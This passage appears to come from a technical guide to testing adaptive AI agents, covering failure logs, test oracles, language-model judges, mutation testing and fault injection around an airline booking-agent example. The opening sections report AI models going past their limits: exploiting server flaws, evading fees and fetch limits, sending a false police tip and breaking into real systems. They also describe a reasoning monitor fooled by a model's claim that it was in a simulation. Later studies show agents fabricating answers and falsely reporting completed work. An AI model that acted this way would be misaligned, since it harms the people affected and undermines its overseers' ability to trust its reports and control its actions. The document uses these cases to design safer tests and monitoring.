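Logs can contain failures that no user noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts failures by its Claude models into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

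On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

The four categories group the cases by what Claude did, but most of the cases have the same cause, which Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping, according to the summary of Anthropic's explanation on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum (*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, 2026). Grouping by cause is more useful to testers here because they can use the cause to design tests for entirely different systems. For the booking agent, a tester could write a request that the fare rules forbid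 and check that the agent tells the passenger so instead of finding a loophole.

Anthropic had already built a test of this type. In September, it analysed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave some signs of being real and some of being simulated, and that had no permitted solution, so it added one. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the test, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

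A recorded incident is also only one of several ways the situation could have gone. In one of the four incidents, a research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the log, it continued the attack in most runs. A tester who relied only on the original record would have wrongly concluded that the model corrects itself.

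After the October report, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic also thought some failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Clearer tasks make testing safer, but users give vague ones every day, and tests with only clear instructions can't show how a system handles those. It seems better to keep some tasks vague and run them on copies of websites, although building realistic copies adds to the cost. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, already added in August, that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, blocks the action and alerts a person.

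Searching logs can miss failures. Anthropic's first search for the security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and overlooked a set that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first pass makes such a search affordable, but it would probably have filtered out a failure that involved no internet access.

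Anthropic also ran its monitors on the known incidents to see which ones they would have caught. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. Any team that reviews logs automatically can run the same test, since it needs only a few past failures.

### Estimating what is still missing

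The two-analyst calculation for design reviews needs two separate lists of hazards. A single set of failure records allows a different estimate, which Alan Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953. If N is the number of failures recorded and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

Suppose the airline's 200 failures fall into 30 kinds, 12 of which appear once. The estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

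This works because removing one failure from the records removes its kind only if that failure was the sole example, which is true of 12 of the 200. So 6% of the failures would have been new to an analyst who knew the other 199, and the next failure should be new about as often.

At ten failures a day, the airline should expect a failure of a kind not on its list about every 40 hours. The 6% is a share of future failures, so it could represent 12 unseen kinds that each cause 0.5% of failures, or 600 that each cause 0.01%. It is also imprecise, because the count of 12 used to calculate it could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, which would make the estimate 4% or 8%.

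The estimate assumes that the failures are independent. If 40 of the 200 came from a single afternoon's outage and were all of one kind not seen at any other time, they should count as one observation, which leaves 161 failures and 13 kinds seen once and raises the estimate to 8%. The estimate also depends on grouping failures consistently. Treating every small variation as a new kind gives a high figure, while merging kinds too freely can bring it down to zero without making the agent any safer.

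An adaptive system violates the assumption that the mix of failures stays the same. The booking agent rewrites its procedure after every case, so at 100,000 requests a day it goes through about two million versions in the 20 days it takes to collect 200 failures. Many of those versions may behave almost identically, but a few changes could matter a great deal. Suppose a major rewrite came just before the last 20 failures, and those 20 include 6 of the 12 kinds seen only once. The estimate is then 6/20, or 30%, for the current procedure and 6/180, or about 3%, for the earlier ones, so the overall 6% is accurate for neither. Twenty failures is a small sample, but plotting when the one-off failures occurred takes almost no effort and can show that a list of failures is out of date.

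### Failures that leave no record

The estimate also applies only to failures that reach the records, and some never do because nobody notices them. The false murder tip went into a spam filter before any detective saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, which was 81 days after Claude sent it.

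Complaints are biased towards failures that hurt the person complaining. If 60% of overcharged passengers complain but only 2% of undercharged ones do, 100 overcharges lead to 60 complaints and 100 undercharges lead to 2. An airline that ranked its tests by number of complaints would treat overcharging as 30 times as common as undercharging. To correct this, it can check a random sample of cases that nobody complained about. If 300 such cases contain no failure, the failure rate among cases without complaints is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule.

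Collections of incidents also depend on who reports them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, a number that probably depends more on how much Anthropic publishes than on how its models compare with others. Another 18 are the cases METR found most interesting among more than 100 instances of cheating it noticed in its own evaluations. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, but an agent that did so would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

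Testers add their own bias when they filter records. Parashar and Fan kept about one crash in ten and removed every crash in which a car was reversing, so their 20 tests could not reveal a problem with reversing, however often it appeared in the original reports.

An adaptive system can also remove a mistake before it causes a recorded failure. If one revision of the booking agent's procedure introduces a mistake that spoils 1 case in 100, and another revision removes it 30 cases later, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that the mistake affects no passengers. The adaptation logic could still reintroduce it and keep it for longer. Saving every version of the procedure costs little, and testers can later run a sample of retired versions through a fixed set of tests, without real passengers, to find mistakes that never led to a complaint.

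## Deciding whether the system reacted correctly

Running old versions of a procedure through a set of tests takes little effort only if testers can also easily tell which runs went wrong. A test oracle is the rule, program or person that decides whether the system's behaviour in a test was acceptable. Crashes are easy to judge because they are failures whatever the program's purpose. In most other cases, a computer can generate thousands of test inputs, but nobody has written down the right output for each one. This is the oracle problem, which *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) traces to a 1982 paper by Weyuker.

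Adaptive systems are harder to judge because several reactions may be acceptable. If the booking agent receives a fare that is a week old, it can read the booking again, ask staff to confirm the fare, or tell the passenger that it cannot finish the request yet. It might do each of these once in three runs of the same test, and an oracle that expects one particular reaction would reject two good runs. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,302 runs by agents that use websites. The fixed rules that came with the tasks accepted only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

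The alternative is to state the constraints that any acceptable reaction must meet. *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms* (Eberhardinger, Anders and colleagues, 2016) does this for power plants that sort themselves into groups as the weather and demand change. Nobody can work out the right grouping in advance, but every plant must belong to exactly one group, and no group may be too large or too small. Any grouping that meets all the constraints passes. The test therefore accepts unforeseen solutions, but also wasteful ones that no constraint rules out.

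The choice of oracle can change the result of a test campaign. *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles* (Evans, Soffa and Elbaum, 2020) found that existing oracles ranked the same driving systems in significantly different orders. Testers should therefore choose the oracle before they see any results.

### Four parts of a proper reaction

A proper reaction to a problem has four parts: noticing it, limiting the harm, recovering or stopping safely, and reporting truthfully what happened. For the stale fare of $300, when the passenger owes $180, the airline could write these checks:

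| Part | Check | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent reads the booking again or asks staff about the fare | Log of tool calls |
| Limiting harm | The agent makes no charge and no booking change until it has a current fare | Log of tool calls |
| Recovering or stopping safely | Either the passenger is on the new flight and has paid $180, or the booking and card are unchanged and staff have the case | Booking and card records |
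| Reporting truthfully | Every flight, amount and completed action in the agent's last message matches the records | Message and records |

The third check allows two endings, so an agent could pass it by handing every case to staff. The tests therefore also need cases where the fare is current and a handover counts as a failure. The first check covers only what the agent did, not whether it had seen evidence against the fare before acting.

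Checking only the final state of the booking would miss many failures. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on simulated airline and shop requests. In 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, depending on the model and the type of request, the model broke a rule, for example by misstating a policy to the customer. A language model made most of the judgements about whether a rule was broken, so the percentages depend on its accuracy.

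Agents often misreport what they have done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. In 45% of the failed airline runs, the agent told the customer that it had completed something the database showed it had not. In a test, the airline controls the database, so a program can compare the agent's claims with the database records.

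When testers run the same task several times, they need a rule for combining the results. In the airline tasks of Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of runs, and it succeeded in all four attempts on 44% of tasks. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, only 13% would have had four successes, so the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. For a check such as "no wrong charge", it makes sense to fail the test if any run fails. For matters of convenience, such as how many questions the agent asks, testers can set an acceptable failure rate instead.

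### Requirements on events and signals over time

Several of these checks concern the order of events, such as whether the current fare arrived before the charge. Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies it to agents' tool calls. A program can check a rule such as "before every charge, the agent has read the booking" with the same result each time, and can block a charge that would break the rule. For a rule such as "every passenger who pays eventually gets a receipt", the program can't report a violation until the case ends, because the receipt may still come.

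Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and score a run by the share of the total weight it satisfies. With twenty equally weighted rules, an agent that charges a card without reading the fare but follows the other nineteen would still score 95%. Breaking a rule that protects passengers' money should therefore fail the whole run. Elkoussy and Perez also check that every name, file path and number in an agent's answer appears in some tool's output. For the booking agent, this check would catch an invented fare but miss the stale $300 fare, because a tool did return it.

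Signal temporal logic extends the language to quantities that vary over time, such as distance and speed. It also replaces a bare pass or fail with a robustness score, which is positive if the run met the requirement, negative if it broke it, and close to zero if the result was close. The score follows a few rules:

- "Distance is at least 5" scores the distance minus 5.
- "Not A" scores the negative of A's score.
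- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" the higher.
- "Always A" takes A's lowest score over the whole period, and "eventually A" its highest.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 5 metres away from people, and a run records distances of 12, 9 and 6.5 metres. The scores are 7, 4 and 1.5, so the run gets the lowest, 1.5. If the robot had then come as close as 4.2 metres, the run would have scored −0.8. The booking agent has fewer continuous quantities, but some of its rules can still be scored this way. If it may charge only on a fare less than 60 minutes old, and it makes three charges on fares 12, 35 and 58 minutes old, the run scores 2. A simple pass would not show how close the third charge came to breaking the rule. The score can also guide search algorithms towards failures.

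The score can mislead when a requirement mixes quantities of different sizes. For example, one requirement in the survey by Corso and colleagues is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. At each moment, the score is the higher of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. Two aircraft at the same height and 1,500 feet apart score 1,000, while two that pass 600 feet apart vertically score 500. The first pair has the better score but could be seconds from a collision. Corso and colleagues mention rescaling the quantities, which requires knowing their ranges. The score also ignores duration, so a robot that spends one second at 4.9 metres scores the same as one that stays there for ten minutes.

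A run can also satisfy a requirement without testing it. For example, "Whenever the camera fails, the car slows down within five seconds" holds in every run where the camera never fails. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a version of the logic that separates the system's inputs from its outputs. This version gives such a run an infinite score, so the tester knows that the run provides no evidence about the reaction.

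### Checks that need no known right answer

Sometimes nobody can state the right decision, but testers know how two decisions should relate, a rule called a metamorphic relation. For example, if a passenger rewords a request, the agent should make the same booking at the same price, and if two identical travellers replace one, the total should double. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final states that two versions of a task produce, so an agent can take different steps or use different words and still pass. Testers of driving software have made changes such as darkening or blurring the camera image, which should not alter the steering much.

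Testers can reuse a relation with little effort because one rule can turn every existing test into a new one. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a search through 1,024 papers that found 191 relations for language tasks. The researchers implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. If a relation is valid and a pair of runs breaks it, at least one of the runs is wrong, but testers still have to find out which and why.

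Comparing one run of each wording can mislead testers when the agent's behavior varies randomly between runs. If the agent fails 10% of the time on either wording, independently, one run will fail and the other succeed in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), even though the wording makes no difference. Testers should therefore compare failure rates over many runs. They need about 200 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%.

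The airline can also compare versions by running 1,000 cases through the old and new procedures. If the outcomes differ in 40, a person needs to review only those 40. But a difference may be an intended improvement, and the comparison doesn't work for tasks the old version never performed. Neither comparing versions nor comparing wordings catches an error that occurs in all of them, such as overcharging every passenger by $120.

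### Language-model judges

Testers often use a language model to judge behaviour that is hard to check with a program, such as whether a message with correct figures still misleads the passenger. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. The judges agreed with the final human labels in 76–91% of runs. Two people labelling the same run agreed 88% of the time before discussion, so the best judges were about as consistent as one person. A simple method that showed GPT-5-mini 48 screenshots was as accurate as one that used six times as much text and image data.

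Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most to a tester. In *AgentRewardBench*, experts found that 30% of the runs the best judge passed had failed. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported harmful side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time.

Judges are also easily misled by an agent's own account. Advani tested how well five judge models, using several sets of instructions, could detect false claims of success. The score was the chance that a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the task's full requirements. Confident closing messages led judges to rate runs more favorably, whether or not the agent had done the work. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83, but it was less accurate when trained on airline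 runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse.

A judge's accuracy depends on what it sees and what it has to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk, took runs known to be correct and planted one fault in each of 300 copies. In 200 of them, the fault left the reply to the customer unchanged, for example when the agent skipped an eligibility check. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these 200, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

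The same model did much better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one, flagging all 200 of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. But it was poor at checking the reply. When Mohammadi added an invented promise, the model caught one wording all 8 times but three other wordings only once in 42 attempts. For the booking agent, it seems better to check the steps and separately compare the final message with the records.

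The judge in that experiment was a small model, and all the judges in these studies are older than today's best models, so current judges may do better. An airline can check by giving its judge pairs of correct and faulty runs and subtracting the share of correct runs it flags from the share of faulty runs it flags.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even an accurate judge gives a misleading failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose the agent fails in 0.1% of cases, and the judge detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of correct runs. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

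| | Real failures | Correct runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

The measured failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged cases are real failures. If the judge's error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

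Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two error rates from a human-labelled sample and includes that sample's uncertainty in the result. In one of its examples, the judge wrongly passes 30% of bad answers, wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and passes 30% of all answers. About 200 labels are then enough for a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

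The formula requires far more labels when failures are rare. If the airline estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.8% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.32%, more than three times too high. An estimate of 1.2% would make the corrected rate negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected results were negative, and one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels. To estimate the booking agent's failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 190,000 correct runs, which is the work the judge was meant to replace.

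The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of the *AgentRewardBench* data in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18–48% in the longest third. If a revised procedure made the booking agent take more steps, the agent's measured failure rate could rise even if it worked just as well.

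Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's own runs. Suppose the judge flags 80 of 1,000 runs, or 8%. People check 100 of those 1,000 runs, chosen at random, and find 6 failures where the judge had flagged 9. The judge overcounted by 3 in 100, so the corrected estimate is 5%. This method doesn't require knowing the judge's error rates. If the judge and the people disagreed on 5 of the 100 runs, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 4 percentage points. In a simulation with four agents, the single formula was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random checks kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points.

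People can check some runs more often than others, as long as they weight each checked run by one divided by its chance of selection. In the example with 100,000 cases, they could check all 1,089 flagged runs, finding the 90 real failures, and then check 3,000 of the unflagged runs, where they would probably find none. If so, by the 3/n rule, at most about 0.1% of the unflagged runs, or 99, would be failures. The true failure rate would then be between 0.09% and 0.19%, after about 4,100 checks instead of 190,000.

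An ordinary 95% interval becomes less reliable when testers recalculate it as results come in. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating the interval after every run, and it contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. They offer a wider interval that remains valid however often testers look, but it assumes that the agent does not change. The airline would therefore have to freeze a version of the procedure during the audit and start again after any revision.

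### Planting errors in the adaptation logic

A set of tests may pass because the system is sound or because the tests are weak. Mutation testing helps testers tell which. They make copies of the system, called mutants, each with one deliberate error, and count how many mutants the tests detect.

*Model Driven Mutation Applied to Adaptative Systems Testing* (Bartel, Baudry and colleagues, 2012) applied this to a web server that reconfigures itself. One of the server's rules adds a file server when the load is high and there are ten or fewer already. Some mutants lacked every rule about a condition such as load, or the rule for one value of it. Others had the actions of two rules swapped, or a changed limit, such as a hundred file servers instead of ten. Bartel and colleagues ran 30 sets of random tests on 130 mutants, with ten sequences of 20 conditions in each set. Each set detected between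 91 and 96 mutants, about 71% on average. Longer sequences gave similar results.

Some mutants go undetected because they don't change the system's behavior, so no test could detect them. Deleting a duplicate rule is an example. Others survive because a test is missing. Raising the limit from ten to a hundred, for instance, matters only when the server already has more than ten file servers, and random conditions may seldom produce that state. A tester who sees this mutant survive can write a sequence that reaches it.

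Bartel and colleagues counted a mutant as detected if it chose a different configuration from the original. This shows that the tests reach the planted error, but not that the oracle would mark the result as wrong. For the booking agent, it is more useful to count a mutant as detected only if the original passes all four checks and the mutant fails at least one. Testers could delete the line about rereading the fare, swap the fees for two ticket types, or change a 24-hour deadline to 2 hours. They could also plant errors in the part that rewrites the procedure, such as making it skip every tenth correction from staff. Such an error appears only over a series of cases, so single-case tests would miss it.

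The language model may also compensate for a planted error by rereading the fare even without the instruction. Eberhardinger and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their power plants, where one mechanism can hide another's mistake, so they inspect intermediate results. When the model compensates, a mutant may fail only one run in ten. Catching a failure that rare takes 29 runs, so forty such mutants would take 1,160 runs, or $116 at ten cents a run.

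Planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones. In a later version of the experiment, Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a language model ran the refund desk itself, 13 of its 60 runs failed, all by stopping too early, and the judge caught only 6. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as if it had solved the problem. None of the planted errors imitated this pattern. Testers can make planted errors more realistic by copying failures from their own records.

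## Injecting faults to test the reaction

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault in something the system relies on, such as a sensor or a tool, and check how the system reacts. Mutation testing, by contrast, checks the tests. Engineers first used fault injection on hardware, flipping bits in processors and memory to imitate the effects of radiation and other interference. Netflix later applied the idea by disabling parts of its own live service, a practice known as chaos engineering.

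### The same task with and without the fault

The tester chooses which fault to inject, where, when and how long it persists. For the booking agent, the tester could make the tool that reads bookings time out on the last read before a charge. A permanent fault recurs on every call until somebody fixes it, a transient fault happens once, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. The fault's persistence determines the correct reaction. If each retry has a 50% chance of success, three retries get past 87.5% of faults. If the fault is permanent, retrying wastes time, and the agent should try another method or hand the case to staff.

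The tester then runs the same task with the fault and without it (a clean run), from the same starting state, and compares the results. Suppose the airline runs 100 such pairs and the agent fails 46 of the runs with the fault. In 14 of those pairs, it also failed the clean run, so the fault may not be the cause. That leaves 32 failures among the 80 tasks the agent passed in the clean run, a loss of 40%. Because the agent's behaviour varies at random, it would have failed some of those 32 even without the fault, and a second clean run of each task gives a rough estimate of how many.

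If the system is adaptive, both runs must use the same version of its procedure, so the tester restores a saved copy before each one. The tester should also keep the version that the agent writes after the faulty run, because a fault can lead the agent to make a harmful change. After a day of time-outs, for example, it might add an instruction to skip the second fare check, which would cause wrong charges long after the tool had recovered. Running a few ordinary cases under the revised procedure would reveal the problem.

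Testers usually inject faults by placing a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes each call through and changes only the chosen replies. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a program that can inject faults into calls to the language model and messages that agents send or receive, as well as tool calls. This program marks each affected step in the log, so a tester can confirm that the fault took effect.

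Some testers inject faults at random moments. *ReliabilityBench* gives every tool call a fixed probability of a fault, 17.5% at its medium setting. At that rate, a case with twelve calls has a 90% chance of at least one fault and contains about two on average. This works for measuring overall toughness, but makes it hard to tell which fault caused a failure.

### Visible errors and misleading data

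Agents handle a visible error much better than a tool reply that looks normal but is wrong. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve kinds of fault, with ten runs of each configuration per fault. The agents passed 184 of 200 runs in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only 95 of 200 in which it returned poor data.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied this difference in 2,100 runs by four agents. They used real files and databases, nine kinds of fault, and 30 tasks that each had an alternative route to the answer. They sorted the final answers into correct ones, honest failures, and fabrications, in which the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Four of the nine faults show the range:

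| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Time-out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. To test whether the content of the reply made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues injected faults at the same call and varied only the reply. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data and 16% when it simply refused the request. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data, where an agent that misses the gap has no reason to think it is inventing anything.

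Testers who count only successes can miss a change for the worse. When Kaynar and colleagues switched off the agents' step-by-step reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed at about 46%, but fabrications rose from 17% to 26%.

When agents could also change file permissions, the agent based on DeepSeek V4 recovered from refusals in 82% of runs instead of 10%. Changing a permission is a good reaction if somebody set it by mistake, but a serious failure if they locked the file on purpose. The tester has to decide before the run which case applies.

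Ranking faults by how much harm they do takes many runs. *ReliabilityBench* reports that rate limits, where a service refuses requests because it has received too many, were the most harmful fault it tested, with a 93.75% pass rate compared with 98.75% for time-outs. With 80 runs of each, those rates are 75 passes and 79 passes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A fault mix taken from bug reports

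Testers also have to decide how often each fault should appear. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) took the proportions from public bug reports about servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A language model sorted 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 software repositories, and about 14,800 of them described failures. In the resulting mix, 91% of faults are permanent, 8% are intermittent and under 1% are transient. Permanent error messages alone make up 66%. The rest includes wrong values, replies of the wrong type, slow replies and calls that never return.

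Their program, MCP-Injector, draws faults from this mix. They ran 25 tasks three times each with two models and three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), under three conditions: no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector that introduced faults. This made 1,350 runs. Scores with the idle injector were close to those without one, so the program itself had little effect on the agents.

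Injecting faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, as rated by a language-model judge that itself makes errors. Most runs still finished, and on tasks that the agents completed both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%, compared with 60% overall. The drop therefore came mainly from poor answers rather than crashes.

The two models were OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. With faults injected, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The estimated difference in that share was −0.009, but its 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit from size. Two models from one family are also weak evidence about models in general. The frameworks seemed to matter more, but that result is uncertain too, because agents on one framework made many more tool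 calls and encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 and 1.8 on the other two.

The fall to 3.23 probably makes the agents' reactions look worse than they were. Once MCP-Injector draws a permanent fault, it applies that fault to every later call to every tool. If the fault is an error, the agent has no working tools, and the correct reaction is to say so. One agent that could not search a map said so, offered to try another approach, and scored 0. Another agent converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Tests of reactions are better when they give honest failure its own category, as Kaynar and colleagues did, and leave the agent some way to succeed.

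The mix also reflects which faults people report, not how often faults occur in use. People report a tool that stays broken, but usually not a time-out that clears on the second attempt. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress profile. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults they injected were transient or intermittent, so we can learn almost nothing from their results about the brief interruptions that a booking agent would meet every day. An airline could get better proportions from its own log of tool calls, which includes the faults that nobody reported.

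Experiments of this size need only modest computing resources. The 1,350 runs took about 58 hours on one desktop computer, plus 18 hours of judging. Repeating runs that had failed for technical reasons brought the computer's total to 237 hours.

### What a failed test proves

Suppose the tool that changes bookings reports success but leaves the booking unchanged, and the agent tells the passenger that they are on the later flight. The agent has failed, but the tester does not yet know how. The agent may have checked the booking and ignored the old flight listed there, or it may never have checked.

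To separate these possibilities, *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recorded when each agent first saw evidence against a false value and when it first used the information. The study ran 1,191 tests on five models with four kinds of fault. It included a case only if an agent could discover the truth with its ordinary tools before using the false value, and injected the fault only if the model had already solved the task without it.

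One of the four faults was the silently dropped booking change. In 141 runs, agents relied on the false report of success 101 times:

| When the agent saw that the booking was unchanged | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the information | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

In 44 runs, the agent accepted the false report and eventually saw contrary evidence, but in only 17 of them did it see that evidence before first using the false information. Those 17 are the only failures that prove an agent disregarded evidence, because in the other 84 failures the agent did not check in time.

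These failures need different remedies. An agent that does not check the booking needs a rule to read it after every change. That rule will not help an agent that sees the old flight in the booking and still confirms the new one. A tester who knew only that the agents had failed 101 of 141 runs could easily choose the wrong remedy.

GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none of its 30. The table alone does not prove that checking prevents failures, because careful models may both check more and make fewer mistakes. But He and colleagues also removed a cue that prompted agents to read the booking again. Without the cue, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

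Agents can miss a fault even when the evidence arrives in time. In another test, the tool's reply gave a false return date that was impossible given the date of the outbound flight. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. Because both dates were in the same reply, a failure in this test does show that the agent overlooked evidence it had.

In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence about the booking came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. By then it had already acted on the report or passed it on, and correcting the statement does not move the passenger to the later flight. The airline should therefore record separately whether the agent avoided the mistake, whether it withdrew the false statement, and whether it fixed the booking.

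### Actions that may already have happened

The opposite problem arises when a confirmation gets lost, because the action may have succeeded without the agent receiving any sign of it. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how the software around a model handles this. Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 cases and replayed them, so the trials needed no further calls to a model. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, using ten kinds of fault, such as a crash just after an action took effect.

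In 200 trials with such crashes or with repeated requests, three simple versions of the software each repeated an action 117 times. The full version never did. It gives every action a fixed identifier, and the receiving system carries out an action with a given identifier only once. This property, idempotency, makes a retry safe but does not reveal whether the first attempt worked, so the full version also queries the receiving system for the outcome. When Xu switched off this query, the software still repeated no actions, but it could not determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes. The airline's passenger would have paid at most once, but nobody would know whether they had paid at all.

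In a follow-up experiment with lost or delayed replies, the simple versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. The other 34 all involved an action that works only from a particular starting state. A booking change can be protected in this way if the request names the old flight, because a second attempt to move the passenger off the 14:00 flight fails once they have left it. The results suggest concentrating tests on actions such as card charges, which have no natural protection of this kind.

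The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu stopped it from saving its records, because it does not mark an action as complete without them. The thousands of trials reuse 24 cases and a receiving system built for the experiment. They are good evidence that these safeguards work as designed, but weak evidence of how often agents repeat actions in real use.

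### Messages between agents

An airline might use several agents, one to look up the fare and another to charge the card. A fault can then enter through the messages between them. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted, delayed and altered such messages in 100 tasks, using three models and three arrangements of agents. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, 80.2% failed.

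Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning nothing signalled a problem when the fault occurred. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, but there were no silent failures when the final message with the evidence never arrived. Incomplete information seems to be as hard to notice in a message as in a tool's reply.

The success rate depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. In two arrangements, all the information passed along a single chain, and about 3% of runs with a fault succeeded. In the third, the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the agent that made the decision, and 53% succeeded. Switching to the third arrangement made 19–27% of failed runs succeed, while switching models did so for 0.2–4.5%.

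The second route helped only when the fault did not affect it. If a fault struck before the evidence existed, the gain was under 0.7 percentage points, and in a smaller test where the fault affected every route, none of 18 runs succeeded. The injector did not disrupt the direct route in the main experiment, so the 53% would probably be lower in a system whose two routes share a network connection. A tester who wants to know whether a backup works should also inject a fault that could disable both routes.

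### Keeping the number of injections small

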